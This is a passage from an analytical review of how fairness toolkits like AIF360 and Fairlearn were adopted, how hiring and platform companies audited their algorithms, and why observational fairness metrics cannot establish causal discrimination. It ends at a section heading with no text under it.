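IBM's AIF360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn appear in public code more often than other toolkits, and researchers who study practitioners have concentrated on them. However, the evidence that companies used them between 2017 and 2020 is weak. Most of the studies date from 2021 or later, and their samples are small or consist of volunteers. The larger counts come from public code, which usually wouldn't show a company's own audits. Taken together, this evidence may not distinguish companies that used a toolkit regularly in those years from companies that never installed it.

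### Interviews and surveys

Kenneth Holstein and colleagues studied industry teams through 35 interviews and a survey with 267 responses. They posted their paper in December 2018, three months after the release of AIF360 and the What-If Tool, and published it in 2019. Few participants can have had much experience with either toolkit, so the study is better evidence of what teams lacked than of which software they chose. In *Fairness Toolkits, A Checkbox Culture?*, Balayn, Yurrita and colleagues (2023) cite it as finding that practitioners had little guidance on how to use fairness methods and had to adapt methods that did not fit their task. For instance, a formula for yes/no decisions does not directly apply to a search engine that ranks results.

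The survey closest to the end of the period is Lee and Singh's *Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits* (2021). They compared six prominent toolkits and assessed whether these suited commercial work, using a focus group, interviews and an anonymous survey of practitioners. In slides on the paper, titled *The Landscape and Gaps in Open Source Fairness Toolkits*, Thirunahari explains that the focus group helped to identify well-known toolkits. The six were therefore included because they were well known, which does not show how often anyone used them.

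The complaints that Lee and Singh collected help explain why a practitioner might try a toolkit and then give up. The software was hard to learn and offered little guidance on choosing a metric. Some results gave users too much information and others oversimplified it, and colleagues without technical training needed someone to explain the results. Practitioners also struggled to adapt the toolkits to their own case and connect them to their existing software. The slides quote a warning that a badly designed toolkit could create "false confidence in flawed algorithms".

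In *Towards Fairness in Practice* (2021), Richardson and colleagues gave 20 practitioners a simulated scenario in which they had to make critical decisions with the help of fairness toolkits, and collected their views in a survey and interviews. The toolkits strongly influenced the participants' decisions, but the way they presented results needed much improvement. This is worrying because people may act on a number they have misunderstood. However, a simulation cannot show whether the same people would use a toolkit at work without a researcher asking them to.

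Deng and colleagues (2022) held 11 sessions in which practitioners said what they were thinking as they used a toolkit, and 56 people answered a follow-up survey. According to Balayn and colleagues, the participants recognized the limits of their own knowledge and wanted help from experts in the field where the model would be used. Balayn and colleagues also report that participants in this group of interview studies often misused toolkits by redefining their modeling task to fit the tools they had.

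Such a change can decide the result of an audit. Suppose the recruitment model in the earlier example predicts a grade from 1 to 5, and the company converts the grades into yes/no decisions because the toolkit's ratio requires them. The model gives 20% of men a 5, 30% a 4 and 30% a 3. It gives 10% of women a 5, 30% a 4 and 50% a 3. If only a 5 counts as a yes, the impact ratio is 10/20, or 0.5. If a 4 also counts, the ratio is 40/50, or 0.8, and the company meets the four-fifths rule. If a 3 counts as well, the model selects 90% of women and 80% of men. The toolkit calculates correctly each time, but its output does not show that the company could have chosen a different cutoff.

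The study by Deng and colleagues is too small to show how common this misuse is. Even a random sample of 56 people would leave a margin of error of about 13 percentage points on a result of 50%. People who volunteer to answer questions about fairness toolkits are also unlikely to be typical of people who build models.

### Do toolkits encourage box-ticking?

Balayn and colleagues examined whether a toolkit changes the way people work. Between April and June 2022 they recruited 30 practitioners from industry and research, 11 of whom had experience with Fairlearn and nine with AIF360. They recruited through personal networks, social media, referrals and the toolkits' own discussion channels. This is a sensible way to reach experienced users, but it means the counts don't show how popular each toolkit is.

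All participants had to develop a model and explain what they would do. People who already knew a toolkit did this once, in an interview of about an hour. The others spent about two hours doing one task, taking a tutorial on either Fairlearn or AIF360, and then doing a second task. Balayn and colleagues could therefore compare newcomers before and after the tutorial, and compare newcomers with experienced users.

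The researchers found that toolkits made participants more aware of algorithmic fairness and more likely to use its methods. Toolkits did not affect how much participants thought about other ethical questions, such as whether the system should be built at all or how the workers who label its data are treated. In some cases, toolkits fostered a "checkbox culture", in which people applied the methods without reflecting on their limitations. Participants' training, personal backgrounds and organizational incentives also mattered.

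The teaching may have increased awareness as much as the software did, since no group took a fairness lesson without a toolkit. The experienced users had chosen to learn a toolkit, so they may already have differed from the newcomers. The interviews are good evidence that box-ticking happens, but a sample of 30 volunteers cannot show how often. It is also unclear how much the toolkits contribute to box-ticking, because a manager who wants a quick sign-off could use a spreadsheet instead.

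Balayn and colleagues describe fairness toolkits as becoming a de facto standard. They cite web pages from RBC Borealis and the consultancy Deloitte, which are weak evidence of how widely the toolkits are used. Searches of public code suggest less use than this description implies.

### Searches of public code

In *Fairness Set and Forgotten* (March 2025), Cannavale, Voria and colleagues searched the code-sharing site GitHub for Python programs that import a fairness toolkit. They covered AIF360, Fairlearn, Aequitas, themis-ml, audit-AI, FairML and TensorFlow Model Remediation, Google's bias-reduction library. They left out the What-If Tool because people mainly use it through its visual interface. Most of the list came from the studies by Lee and Singh and by Deng and colleagues, so a toolkit that earlier researchers had overlooked would be missing here too.

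The search found 1,096 repositories, which are project folders with a record of every change. Two of the researchers read through them and sorted them by purpose:

- 275 reproduced the experiments in research papers.
- 258 contained teaching material or other academic code.
- 115 were fairness tools themselves, and another 15 were copies of known toolkits.
- 84 were general tools for machine learning.
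- 25 were toy projects.
- 31, or 2.8%, seemed to apply machine learning to a practical problem.

The rest either fitted none of these categories or had a purpose the researchers could not determine. After removing copies, duplicates and projects that imported a toolkit only in documentation, the researchers were left with 20 distinct applied projects.

Cannavale and colleagues conclude that open-source projects rarely adopt fairness toolkits. This may well be true, but the 2.8% is not an adoption rate, because the search began with repositories that already imported a toolkit. Most of those repositories came from researchers, teachers and students. Calculating an adoption rate would require a count of all comparable machine-learning projects, including those without a toolkit. Some applied projects may also be among the 197 repositories that the researchers left unclassified, for example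 because the description was missing or not in English.

In the latest versions of the 20 projects, the researchers found 106 calls to toolkit functions. Of these, 99 measured or displayed bias and seven tried to reduce it. Fifty of the calls were to Fairlearn's metrics module, and 27 were to an AIF360 module that works with the library scikit-learn. The totals below combine each toolkit's modules.

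| Toolkit | Calls that measure bias | Calls that try to reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Fairlearn | 50 | 1 |
| AI Fairness 360 | 34 | 6 |
| Aequitas | 11 | 0 |
| themis-ml | 4 | 0 |
| audit-AI, FairML, TensorFlow Model Remediation | 0 | 0 |

Fairlearn and AIF360 account for 91 of the 106 calls. audit-AI, which pymetrics built for hiring, does not appear. The table is a rough guide to popularity at best, because one notebook can call the same function 30 times. The search program also missed calls made under abbreviated names, and the researchers did not estimate how many it missed.

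Nearly all the calls measure bias. This may be partly because measuring a model doesn't change it, whereas an algorithm that reduces bias changes the data, the model or its outputs and may make the model less accurate. Cannavale and colleagues add that such algorithms may not fit a team's existing software. Teams can also respond to a gap without a toolkit, such as by collecting better data or dropping a feature, so the seven calls out of 106 that used bias-reducing algorithms don't show how often teams acted on what they found.

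Many of the 20 projects may not be "applied" in the ordinary sense. KServe, a platform for running machine-learning models, has 4,099 GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like or want to follow. None of the other 19 has more than two. Two repository names include IE7374, which looks like a course number. Those two projects and five others started in the autumn of 2024 and were last changed on December 9 or 10, which would fit end-of-term coursework.

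In *Fairness Set and Forgotten*, Cannavale and colleagues report that code for measuring bias was usually added early, changed little and lasted for a median of about 620 days. Code for reducing bias appeared in only four projects, was added one to two years later and lasted for a median of 140 days. They infer that developers check fairness once and then neglect it, and they recommend continuous monitoring.

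Their list of dates casts doubt on this inference. KServe is the only one of the 20 projects with more than 620 days between its first and last recorded changes, so the median must either depend heavily on KServe or include time after other projects had stopped. Unchanged code in an abandoned student project is not evidence that anyone is neglecting a system in use. The advice to keep monitoring is still reasonable, because a model's error rates can change as its applicants change.

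The researchers also analyzed the notes that developers attached to 128 changes in their use of the toolkits. The most common themes were updating a model and uploading files. Developers mentioned reducing bias in fewer than 5% of the notes and seldom explained why they had chosen a metric or threshold. This makes the work harder to check, because the choice of metric, threshold or reference group can determine whether a model passes.

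The study provides almost no information about 2017 to 2020, because KServe is the only one of the 20 projects with any recorded history before June 2021.

### A broader search and more misuse

Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, ran a similar search in the same month, covering 13 libraries. They began with 1,885 repositories and kept 204 after confirming that the code called a fairness library. About 71% of these were for learning and exploration, and the other 60 addressed problems the researchers considered real-world. Credit approval and model monitoring services were the most common uses among the 60.

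Das and colleagues found three times as many applied projects as Cannavale and colleagues, partly because they define the term more broadly. They count general software for building models, even when its developers tested it only on standard research datasets. Cannavale and colleagues put general tools in a separate category. Das and colleagues acknowledge that the growth they observed in fairness projects may only reflect the growth of machine learning overall.

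Some of the 60 projects come from the toolkits' own makers. One uses Aequitas to check predictions about which HIV patients will stay in care, and it belongs to the same GitHub account as Aequitas. Another, from IBM, helps developers deploy models. The closest example to an audit inside a company is an internship project, named after the firm Verafin, that audits a fraud-detection model.

Of the 204 repositories, 66% used a fairness library on the data before training, 43% used one after evaluating the model, and some did both. Checking only the training data cannot detect a disparity that the model adds, so more than half of these projects may never have tested their models' decisions for disparities.

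Das and colleagues print a code fragment as an example of reducing bias, but it seems to contain a serious mistake. It subtracts 0.5 from AIF360's disparate-impact ratio and takes the absolute value. The result is 0.5 when men and women are selected at equal rates (a ratio of 1) and 0 when women are selected at half the rate of men. If the programmer meant this as a distance from fairness, with 0 as the ideal, a model that selects women at half the rate of men would score best. In another repository, the only call to Google's Fairness Indicators prepares a dataset and, as Das and colleagues point out, has no effect on fairness. A search for imports would count both repositories as using a fairness toolkit.

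Users' questions suggest the same lack of expertise. Das and colleagues collected 989 problem reports and 3,223 comments from the libraries' public discussion pages. Users reported installation problems and bugs, but they also struggled to decide what fairness meant in their situation, which method to follow and how to check the results after trying to reduce bias. People mostly post on these pages when something has gone wrong, so the posts are useful as examples but can't reliably show how many users have trouble.

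### Why company code may look different

A company can run a free toolkit on its own computers without publishing anything. It has good reasons to keep the code private, because an audit handles personal records and a bad result could help someone sue. The 20 projects on GitHub therefore don't show whether companies use the toolkits widely in-house or not at all.

Companies can also measure the same things without importing a toolkit in code that a search would find. A selection ratio takes a line or two of code, and Cannavale and colleagues suggest that practitioners may prefer to write their own checks with tools they already know. Customers of Amazon's SageMaker Clarify may work entirely within Amazon's cloud service. Das and colleagues also removed real-world projects with only one contributor, which they labeled "private", and this makes company use even harder to see.

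Companies may not behave like the volunteers and students on GitHub. A bank's regulators and legal department might lead it to measure fairness more often, or its deadlines might keep it from measuring at all. Companies also have managers, which most of the GitHub projects lack. Cannavale and colleagues cite earlier work by some of their own group, which found that managers play a key role in whether software teams in industry adopt fairness toolkits.

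### Upkeep

A toolkit needs maintenance to keep working with new versions of Python and to correct errors in its formulas. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) examined about 60 fairness tools on GitHub, although it gives the number as 50, 61 and 62 in different places. It classed 32% as active, 63% as inactive and 5% as archived, meaning the owner had closed the repository to changes. It also reports that 53% of the projects became inactive within three years.

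A project counted as active if it had at least one change in the previous six months. Mim and colleagues predicted each tool's status with a statistical model trained on 1,003 other repositories, rather than applying this rule by hand, so individual labels may be wrong even if the overall picture is right. Tools from industry and other organizations outside universities tended to be maintained most consistently.

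Fairlearn, AIF360 and Aequitas were in the active group. Fairlearn and Aequitas received proposed changes steadily each year, although Aequitas took more than 200 days on average to resolve a reported problem. Interest in the What-If Tool rose sharply at first and then declined, while audit-AI gained stars slowly. AIF360 was the most popular of three toolkits by number of forks (copies people make to modify the code), with 838 compared with 418 for Fairlearn and 74 for FairML, but Fairlearn had more calls in the applied projects. A fork takes one click and may never lead to any work, so neither ranking establishes which toolkit practitioners used more.

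The data from Mim and colleagues, which end in 2024, are good evidence that three of the main toolkits from 2017 to 2020 lasted longer than most fairness software, but they cannot show which ones are still actively maintained in late 2026. Even a current list of maintained toolkits would reveal little about use, because a company can keep running an old version long after its developers stop working on it.

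## Reports of company audits

A few companies have published tests of their own systems or let outsiders examine them. Their reports show how firms apply fairness criteria in much more detail than public code does. However, most of these companies chose to publish, and a company with a bad result has good reason to withhold it, so the reports are poor evidence of how often commercial systems disadvantage a group. They are better evidence of which criterion a company picked and whether its public claims match what it measured.

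| Company | Who ran the tests | Sensitive attributes | Main criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| pymetrics | Northeastern University, with funding from pymetrics | Self-reported sex and race | Impact ratio of at least 0.8 |
| HireVue | HireVue, with a review by the consultancy ORCAA | Sex, race, ethnicity and age | Impact ratio and a test of chance |
| LinkedIn | LinkedIn | Gender; later, estimated race | Proportional representation in 2019, sufficiency in 2023 |
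| Facebook | Facebook | Mainly sex and age | Outcome rates at the cut-off |

None of the reports credits its results to AIF360 or Fairlearn. pymetrics and LinkedIn publicly released some of their testing code, as audit-AI and the LinkedIn Fairness Toolkit (LiFT). Facebook kept its Fairness Flow software in-house, and ORCAA does not name the software that HireVue used.

### Why hiring firms test selection rates

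pymetrics and HireVue sell tests to employers, and both built their checks around the four-fifths rule. The reason is largely legal. In a disparate-impact case under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against job discrimination, a large gap in selection rates can oblige an employer to justify its test, even if nobody intended to discriminate. That may take an expensive study of how well the test predicts performance. A vendor can lower this risk for its clients by keeping selection rates similar. The ratio is also cheap to compute, since it needs no record of how the people hired went on to perform. However, the four-fifths rule does not bind courts, which often look at statistical significance too.

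Since 1991, the statute has required the worker to show that the employer uses "a particular employment practice that causes a disparate impact", so a gap alone is not enough to win the case. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the state made candidates for promotion pass a written test. About 54% of the Black candidates and 80% of the white candidates passed, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23% of the Black candidates and 14% of the white candidates, and argued that this final result cleared it of liability. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the test had kept some Black candidates from reaching the next stage.

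The same logic can defeat a claim. Suppose an employer uses an online game followed by an interview. Half the men and half the women pass the game, and 40% of those men and 20% of those women pass the interview. Overall, the employer hires 20% of the men and 10% of the women, but a woman who sued over the game would lose because the gap arose in the interviews.

Tracing a gap to one stage requires data that the employer may not have. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, covered seven stages of hiring, including employers' decisions. The gender gap in shortlisting fell from 6.5 percentage points in 2017 to 1.3 in 2022. The agency lacked key information about how its vendor's software matched candidates to jobs. A worker who traces a gap to one stage has shown only that the practice at that stage produced it, not that any person or model responded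 to race or sex.

Federal agencies have largely withdrawn from disparate-impact enforcement. In April 2025, President Trump ordered them to give it low priority (Executive Order 14281), and that September the EEOC decided to close nearly all pending charges that rested on disparate impact alone. The Justice Department's 2026 opinion and the EEOC's plan to rescind parts of its guidelines go further. None of these steps repeals the statute, so workers themselves can still sue employers, and vendors still have a reason to monitor their ratios.

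### pymetrics

Applicants to a pymetrics client play twelve short psychological games. Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the client's successful employees, usually 50 to 100 people, from a sample of other players. It then tests the model on a third group, typically more than 10,000 past players who volunteered their sex and race. It calculates each group's pass rate with the cut-off at the 50th percentile of scores and again at the 70th. The company says that it releases a model only if the impact ratio is at least 0.8 at both cut-offs.

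In March 2020, pymetrics signed a contract with Northeastern University for an audit of this claim, and the researchers did the work that summer. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (2021), describe how they tried to stay independent. The company paid the university through a grant before seeing the findings and did not know in advance which tests the researchers would run. The researchers could publish bad results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problem. The contract and the budget are public. Four pymetrics employees co-authored the paper, but the researchers state that these four did not write or alter the methods or results.

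Wilson and colleagues received the code from seven completed client projects, the data for one of them, and a blank template of the code. They found that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly. They also fed in manipulated data about a client's employees, as a client who wanted a biased model might do. Each time, the code either found a model that met the four-fifths rule or would not let them continue. The code allowed a pymetrics data scientist to skip the test and release a model, but the company required a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the researchers considered reasonable protection.

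The auditors also read the code and found that the models did not take sex or race as an input. The training data contained no obvious proxies, such as zip codes. This is good evidence against the crudest form of direct discrimination, and comparing selection rates could not have provided it. It does not rule out subtler proxies. Men and women differed significantly on 30 of the 64 game features by one statistical test and on 19 by another, so a model could in principle infer sex from the way people play.

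Missing data was another possible weakness. When players skip a game, pymetrics fills the gap with the median value for all players. Black players differed from white and Asian players in how many games they missed, so this method could have distorted the ratios. Wilson and colleagues recalculated them with other ways of filling the gaps, and the model they tested still met the four-fifths rule at cut-offs up to the 80th percentile.

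The auditors could not check directly whether the test players resembled the people who apply for a particular job. If the two groups differ, a model can pass before release and fail in use. pymetrics said it retests models on real applicants and replaces those that fail, but the audit did not cover that process.

The researchers had also agreed beforehand not to question the four-fifths rule or the choice of groups. They did not test combinations of race and sex, so a model could have passed while selecting few Black women. pymetrics was interested in such combinations, but the paper explains that a company may invite a legal dispute if it gives up accuracy to meet a standard that regulators don't require. The audit also did not settle whether the games predict job performance, which an employer would have to show if a worker established a disparity. Wilson and colleagues concluded that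 pymetrics had passed, subject to these limits.

### HireVue

HireVue scores recorded video interviews and games. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a firm led by the data scientist Cathy O'Neil, to review one use of its software in April and May 2020. The software rated early-career candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability and teamwork, and ranked them. The highest-ranked candidates went on to an interview, the lowest-ranked were rejected, and a person reviewed the rest.

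ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) mainly describes documents and conversations. ORCAA interviewed HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and organizations that represent minority and neuro-atypical candidates, then asked HireVue to plan a response to their main concerns. HireVue had already been testing its models for adverse impact.

HireVue's procedure combines the impact ratio with other measures. If 75% of men and 70% of women pass, the ratio is 0.93, which counts as no evidence of a practically significant effect if there are at least 50 people in each group and 400 overall. A ratio slightly below 0.8 counts as inconclusive if the odds ratio is between 0.7 and 1.4 and Cohen's h, which measures the distance between two proportions, is below 0.2. HireVue also runs a z-test at the 5% level. It withholds an assessment only if it finds both practical and statistical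 evidence of adverse impact. If the evidence is partial or inconclusive, it advises the client not to reject candidates based on the assessment.

The extra measures are less likely to flag a disparity when few people pass. If 12% of men and 9% of women pass, the impact ratio is 0.75, the odds ratio is 0.73, and Cohen's h is about 0.1. HireVue could therefore call the result inconclusive even with 10,000 people in each group, when the gap would be nearly seven times its standard error.

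Two of HireVue's other choices matter for the causal question. It removes features that correlate strongly with race, gender or age only if they also add little to the prediction, so a strong proxy that predicts well can stay in the model. The models also learn partly from the ratings of trained human reviewers. ORCAA found that the models accurately predicted these ratings and the results of psychometric tests, but this accuracy does not show that the ratings are unbiased.

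HireVue used to send about 5% of videos to human reviewers because they contained too little speech to score. Minority candidates gave more very short answers, so more of their videos went to reviewers. After the audit prompted an analysis, HireVue began to score short answers by algorithm, and this difference disappeared. The report does not show whether these candidates then did better than they had with human reviewers.

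The impact ratio also leaves out people who start an assessment but don't finish it. HireVue found suggestive evidence that some groups abandon assessments more often, and Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) reported concern about hidden selection bias in all of the company's data. Suppose 100 men and 100 women start an assessment, 20 of the women quit, and half of each group's finishers pass. Then 50 men and 40 women pass, so the ratio is 1.0 among finishers but 0.8 among everyone who started.

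ORCAA concluded that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also wrote that the audit was not comprehensive, that the case was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business, and that it had accepted HireVue's word about which fixes were in place. The audit did not cover custom assessments, which predict outcomes a client chooses, such as sales.

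In its press release, HireVue (2021) quoted the favorable conclusion and called the audited assessment "a representative use case". It repeated the word "representative" in its blog post *Industry leadership*. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* accused the company of misrepresenting the audit and of putting the report behind a nondisclosure agreement. The first charge is largely justified, because HireVue called the case representative when ORCAA had explicitly left that question open. But Brookings slightly overstates ORCAA's caveat.

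Brookings considered the pymetrics audit much more thorough than the HireVue review because the pymetrics auditors examined code and data themselves. However, it objected that they had not disclosed bias statistics for the finished models. Brookings suggested that under a clear set of standards, the HireVue review might count only as a case study.

### LinkedIn

LinkedIn has published tests of its own rankings since 2019. *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (2019) describes the first major one, which concerned the list of candidates that a recruiter sees after a search. The method calculates the share of each gender among people who meet the search terms and reorders the list to match. If 30% of these people are women, the top ten must contain three women and the top 25 must contain seven or eight. In an experiment on a random half of recruiters, the share of searches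 with representative results rose from 33% to 95%.

This criterion is independence within the group of people who meet the search terms. Like a comparison of certificate holders in the hiring example, it can hide unfairness in the terms themselves.

By 2023 LinkedIn had adopted a different default. In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) require sufficiency for systems that allocate scarce opportunities. They call it predictive parity, a name other researchers often reserve for the condition on accepted people. They treat the earlier reordering as a matter of "product equity", which product teams should decide separately. They accept that sufficiency may preserve existing social inequalities, and describe this as a conscious choice.

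The case study is a LinkedIn feature that recommends profiles similar to the one a person is viewing. The model gave women scores that were too low, since women formed more connections than men with the same score. The gap was 13.3% by LinkedIn's measure. The team tried to reduce it without using gender, by adding or selecting other model inputs, but the best of these attempts left a gap of 10.7%. Adjusting the scores separately for men and women removed the gap in tests on past data. A live experiment also showed a smaller gap, along with 2% more clicks and other actions on profiles.

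The team also looked for the cause. Men and women appeared among the recommended members in fairly similar numbers, and a review found no unjustifiable features. An analysis of the model's errors divided the data by gender before most other characteristics, which the team took as a sign that gender was a driving factor. But this mostly restates the original finding that errors differ by gender, and does not show whether the model evaluates women's profiles incorrectly or, for example, viewers respond differently to men and women.

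LinkedIn calls its standard "equal AI treatment", which is easy to confuse with disparate treatment. After the adjustment, a man and a woman with identical features can receive different scores because of their gender. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge this apparent paradox and define equal treatment as scores that predict equally well for each group. The definition is statistically coherent, but a test that changed only the gender on a profile could still find a direct effect of gender in a system that meets the standard.

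Testing for racial bias was harder, because only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have reported their race. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a member's surname and location to estimate the probability that they belong to each racial group. Encryption prevents any team from seeing both these estimates and the model's scores. The paper reports no statistically significant racial bias in two ranking systems.

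This is less reassuring than it sounds. Errors in the estimates can hide real gaps, and LinkedIn flags a disparity only when the groups' confidence intervals do not overlap. If one group's result is 0.50 and another's is 0.535, each with a margin of error of 0.02, the intervals overlap and LinkedIn flags no disparity. But a direct test of the difference gives a p-value of about 0.015, assuming the two estimates are independent.

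An outside audit of LinkedIn's recruiter search had less favorable results. In *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*, Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) ran the same searches on five consecutive days without the company's help and inferred the gender and race of the people listed. Minority groups were underrepresented near the top of many lists, and some groups' positions changed more from day to day than others'.

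The two sets of results may be compatible. LinkedIn may have changed its system since 2019, and the outsiders had to guess people's gender. The 2019 rule is also loose at the very top of the ranking. If women are 30% of the qualified candidates, their expected number in the top three is 0.9, which the rule allows LinkedIn to round down to zero.

### Facebook

Facebook built Fairness Flow in 2018 and tried it first on its system for recommending jobs. It compared the quality of recommendations for men and women and for people over and under 40. According to Quartz's *Facebook says it has a tool to detect bias*, the company did not say whether it had found any bias.

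Facebook's fullest account of its Fairness Flow software is *How we're using Fairness Flow to help build AI* (2021). An engineer gives the software a model's predictions, the true outcomes and each person's group, and it reports how well the model performs for each group. Using it was optional. The post's two writers also worked with other Facebook staff on a research paper, *Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which explains the choice of criterion.

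If a missed cancer is c times as bad as unnecessary treatment, a doctor minimizes total harm by treating everyone whose probability of cancer exceeds 1/(1 + c), which is 20% if c is 4. The same cut-off is best for men and women, even if cancer is more common in one group, as long as each kind of mistake is equally harmful to both.

To test a model that removes abusive posts, an analyst looks at posts scored right at the cut-off and measures what share of each group's posts break the rules. If the share is 60% for one group and 80% for another, the system removes the first group's posts on weaker evidence. This test resembles sufficiency, but applies only at the cut-off.

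Bakalar and colleagues reject equal error rates partly because easy cases distort them. If a system wrongly removes 10 of a group's 100 harmless but borderline posts, its false positive rate for that group is 10%. If the group also posts 900 birthday greetings and the system removes none of them, the rate falls to 1%, although the system treats the borderline posts as before.

They extend the idea to the people who label posts, whose decisions come without a score. The method assumes that a labeler forms an impression of how bad each post is, and that these impressions follow one bell curve for harmless posts and another for abusive ones. The labeler's error rates and the share of posts that are abusive can then be used to calculate the cut-off, which is how likely a post must be to be abusive before the labeler flags it. Suppose labelers wrongly flag 2.3% of harmless posts and miss 16% of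 abusive ones in each of two groups. If 10% of the first group's posts are abusive, the cut-off for that group is 33%. If 20% of the second group's posts are abusive, its cut-off is 53%, so the labelers are more lenient towards the second group even though their error rates are the same for both.

This method compares labelers' decisions with those of experts, so it cannot detect a bias that the experts share. The authors also report that they sometimes lacked the data to compare groups, and that internet platforms rarely collect information about race. Their examples are hypothetical, and neither publication contains results for a real Facebook product, so Fairness Flow shows how the company measured fairness but not how its products performed. On the day of the blog post, VentureBeat's *AI experts warn Facebook's anti-bias tool is completely insufficient* reported criticism from outside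 experts.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City began enforcing Local Law 144 in July 2023. The law bars employers from using an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested the tool within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. It covers tools that replace or substantially assist human judgment.

If the tool selects people, the auditor calculates impact ratios from their selection rates. If it produces scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone tested. Suppose a tool scores 200 applicants:

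| | Applicants | Above the median | Rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 80 | 48 | 60% | 1.00 |
| White women | 50 | 26 | 52% | 0.87 |
| Black men | 30 | 12 | 40% | 0.67 |
| Black women | 40 | 14 | 35% | 0.58 |

The auditor must also report the ratios for sex and race separately. Here 60 of the 110 men and 40 of the 90 women score above the median, so the ratio for women is 0.81. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.65. The scores would have met the four-fifths rule in an audit by sex alone, which would have missed the low rate for Black women. The pymetrics audit left out this kind of gap.

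The median can be a poor guide to an employer's actual decisions. If this employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, including 12 white men and one Black woman, the selection rates for these two groups are 15% and 2.5%. The ratio of these rates is 0.17, but the published figure would still be 0.58.

The law does not set a minimum ratio or require an employer to explain the cause of a gap. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.3 has met the duty to publish, although it may have given a worker evidence for a disparate-impact claim.

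Few employers have published audit reports. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 of the notices that the law requires employers to give candidates. An employer can decide that its tool does not assist human judgment enough to fall under the law, and outsiders usually cannot check. A missing report may therefore mean that the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt, or has ignored the law, which is the problem the title refers to. Employers with bad results may also have chosen not to publish, so the published ratios are not a fair sample.

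The New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints and had received only two in about two years. The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 helpline, and three quarters did not reach the right place. The department had examined 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, whereas the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

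### What firms told the public

In defense of these audits, most of the people who did the measuring were looking for disparities and did not claim to identify causal discrimination. Wilson and colleagues described at length what they had not tested, and Facebook told its engineers that differences between groups "aren't always an indication of a fairness concern" and that engineers should look for the source of those differences.

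The defense is weaker for the companies' marketing. In a white paper, pymetrics (2023) stated that "we proactively debias each of our algorithms" to comply with EEOC regulations. The Northeastern audit supports this if "debias" means keeping the impact ratio above 0.8 in the company's standard process in 2020. It does not establish legal compliance, which can also depend on statistical significance and on whether the games are job-related. Kelly Trindel of pymetrics had explained that compliance experts consider a hiring procedure fair only if it involves neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact. The four-fifths rule addresses only disparate impact, and inspecting a model's inputs is only a partial check for disparate treatment.

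HireVue still presents outside audits as a mark of quality, stating in its *AI Explainability Statement* (2025) that third parties routinely audit its tools against professional and regulatory standards. Its own tests still focus on gaps between groups. HireVue's *AI Readiness Guide* lists the four-fifths rule and Fisher's exact test, and describes a training method that penalizes differences between groups' scores. This training should reduce the gaps, but it also makes the tests weaker evidence about anything other than those gaps, because HireVue has built the model to do well on them.

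The clearest mismatch is in Harver's public introduction to BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2025), an audit under Local Law 144. Harver, which bought pymetrics in 2022, writes that the findings indicate compliance with the audit requirements, "ensuring that our tools are fair and unbiased". Compliance cannot ensure this, because an audit can report any ratio and still meet the law's requirements.

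## Proofs that observational criteria cannot identify causal discrimination

The toolkits and most of the company audits measured gaps between groups without establishing what caused them. Critics argue that no formula using only recorded data could have established the cause. One can prove this mathematically by describing two ways of making decisions that produce identical records, even though only one of them discriminates.

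### One table from two processes

Suppose a company considers 100 applicants from a blue group and 100 from a green group. It records each applicant's group, their score (high or low), and the decision.

| | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|
| High score, hired | 60 | 40 |
| High score, rejected | 0 | 0 |
| Low score, hired | 0 | 0 |
| Low score, rejected | 40 | 60 |

In one world, a high score is a certificate that applicants earned before they applied, and the company hires everyone who has it, regardless of group. In the other, a manager interviews the applicants and favors the blue group. The manager would have hired 50 people from each group on merit alone, but instead hires 60 blue applicants and 40 green ones. The manager then records a high score for everyone hired and a low score for everyone else.

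An auditor who sees only the table will get the same results in both worlds. The impact ratio is 40/60, or 0.67, which fails the four-fifths rule. The chi-squared statistic is 8 (p ≈ 0.005), so chance is an unlikely explanation. The gap disappears among people with the same score, because the company hired everyone with a high score and nobody with a low one, so an auditor who relied on that comparison would clear the manager.

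More applicants in the same proportions would not resolve the uncertainty, since it does not come from sampling. A better statistic would not resolve it either, because any statistic calculated from the table has the same value in each world, while whether the company's decisions depended on group differs between the worlds.

The difference appears only when someone intervenes. In both worlds, P(hired | score = high) is 1. If every applicant received the certificate, the company in the first world would hire them all, so P(hired | do(score = high)) would also be 1. In the manager's world, changing the scores would come too late to affect the hiring decisions, so the company would still hire half the applicants.

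A column of dates could settle this particular case by showing whether the scores came before the decisions. But the auditor would still need to know, from outside the table, that causes come before effects and that the manager did not backdate the scores. Requiring the certificate may still be unfair, but nobody in that world decides by group.

### Two lenders with the same data

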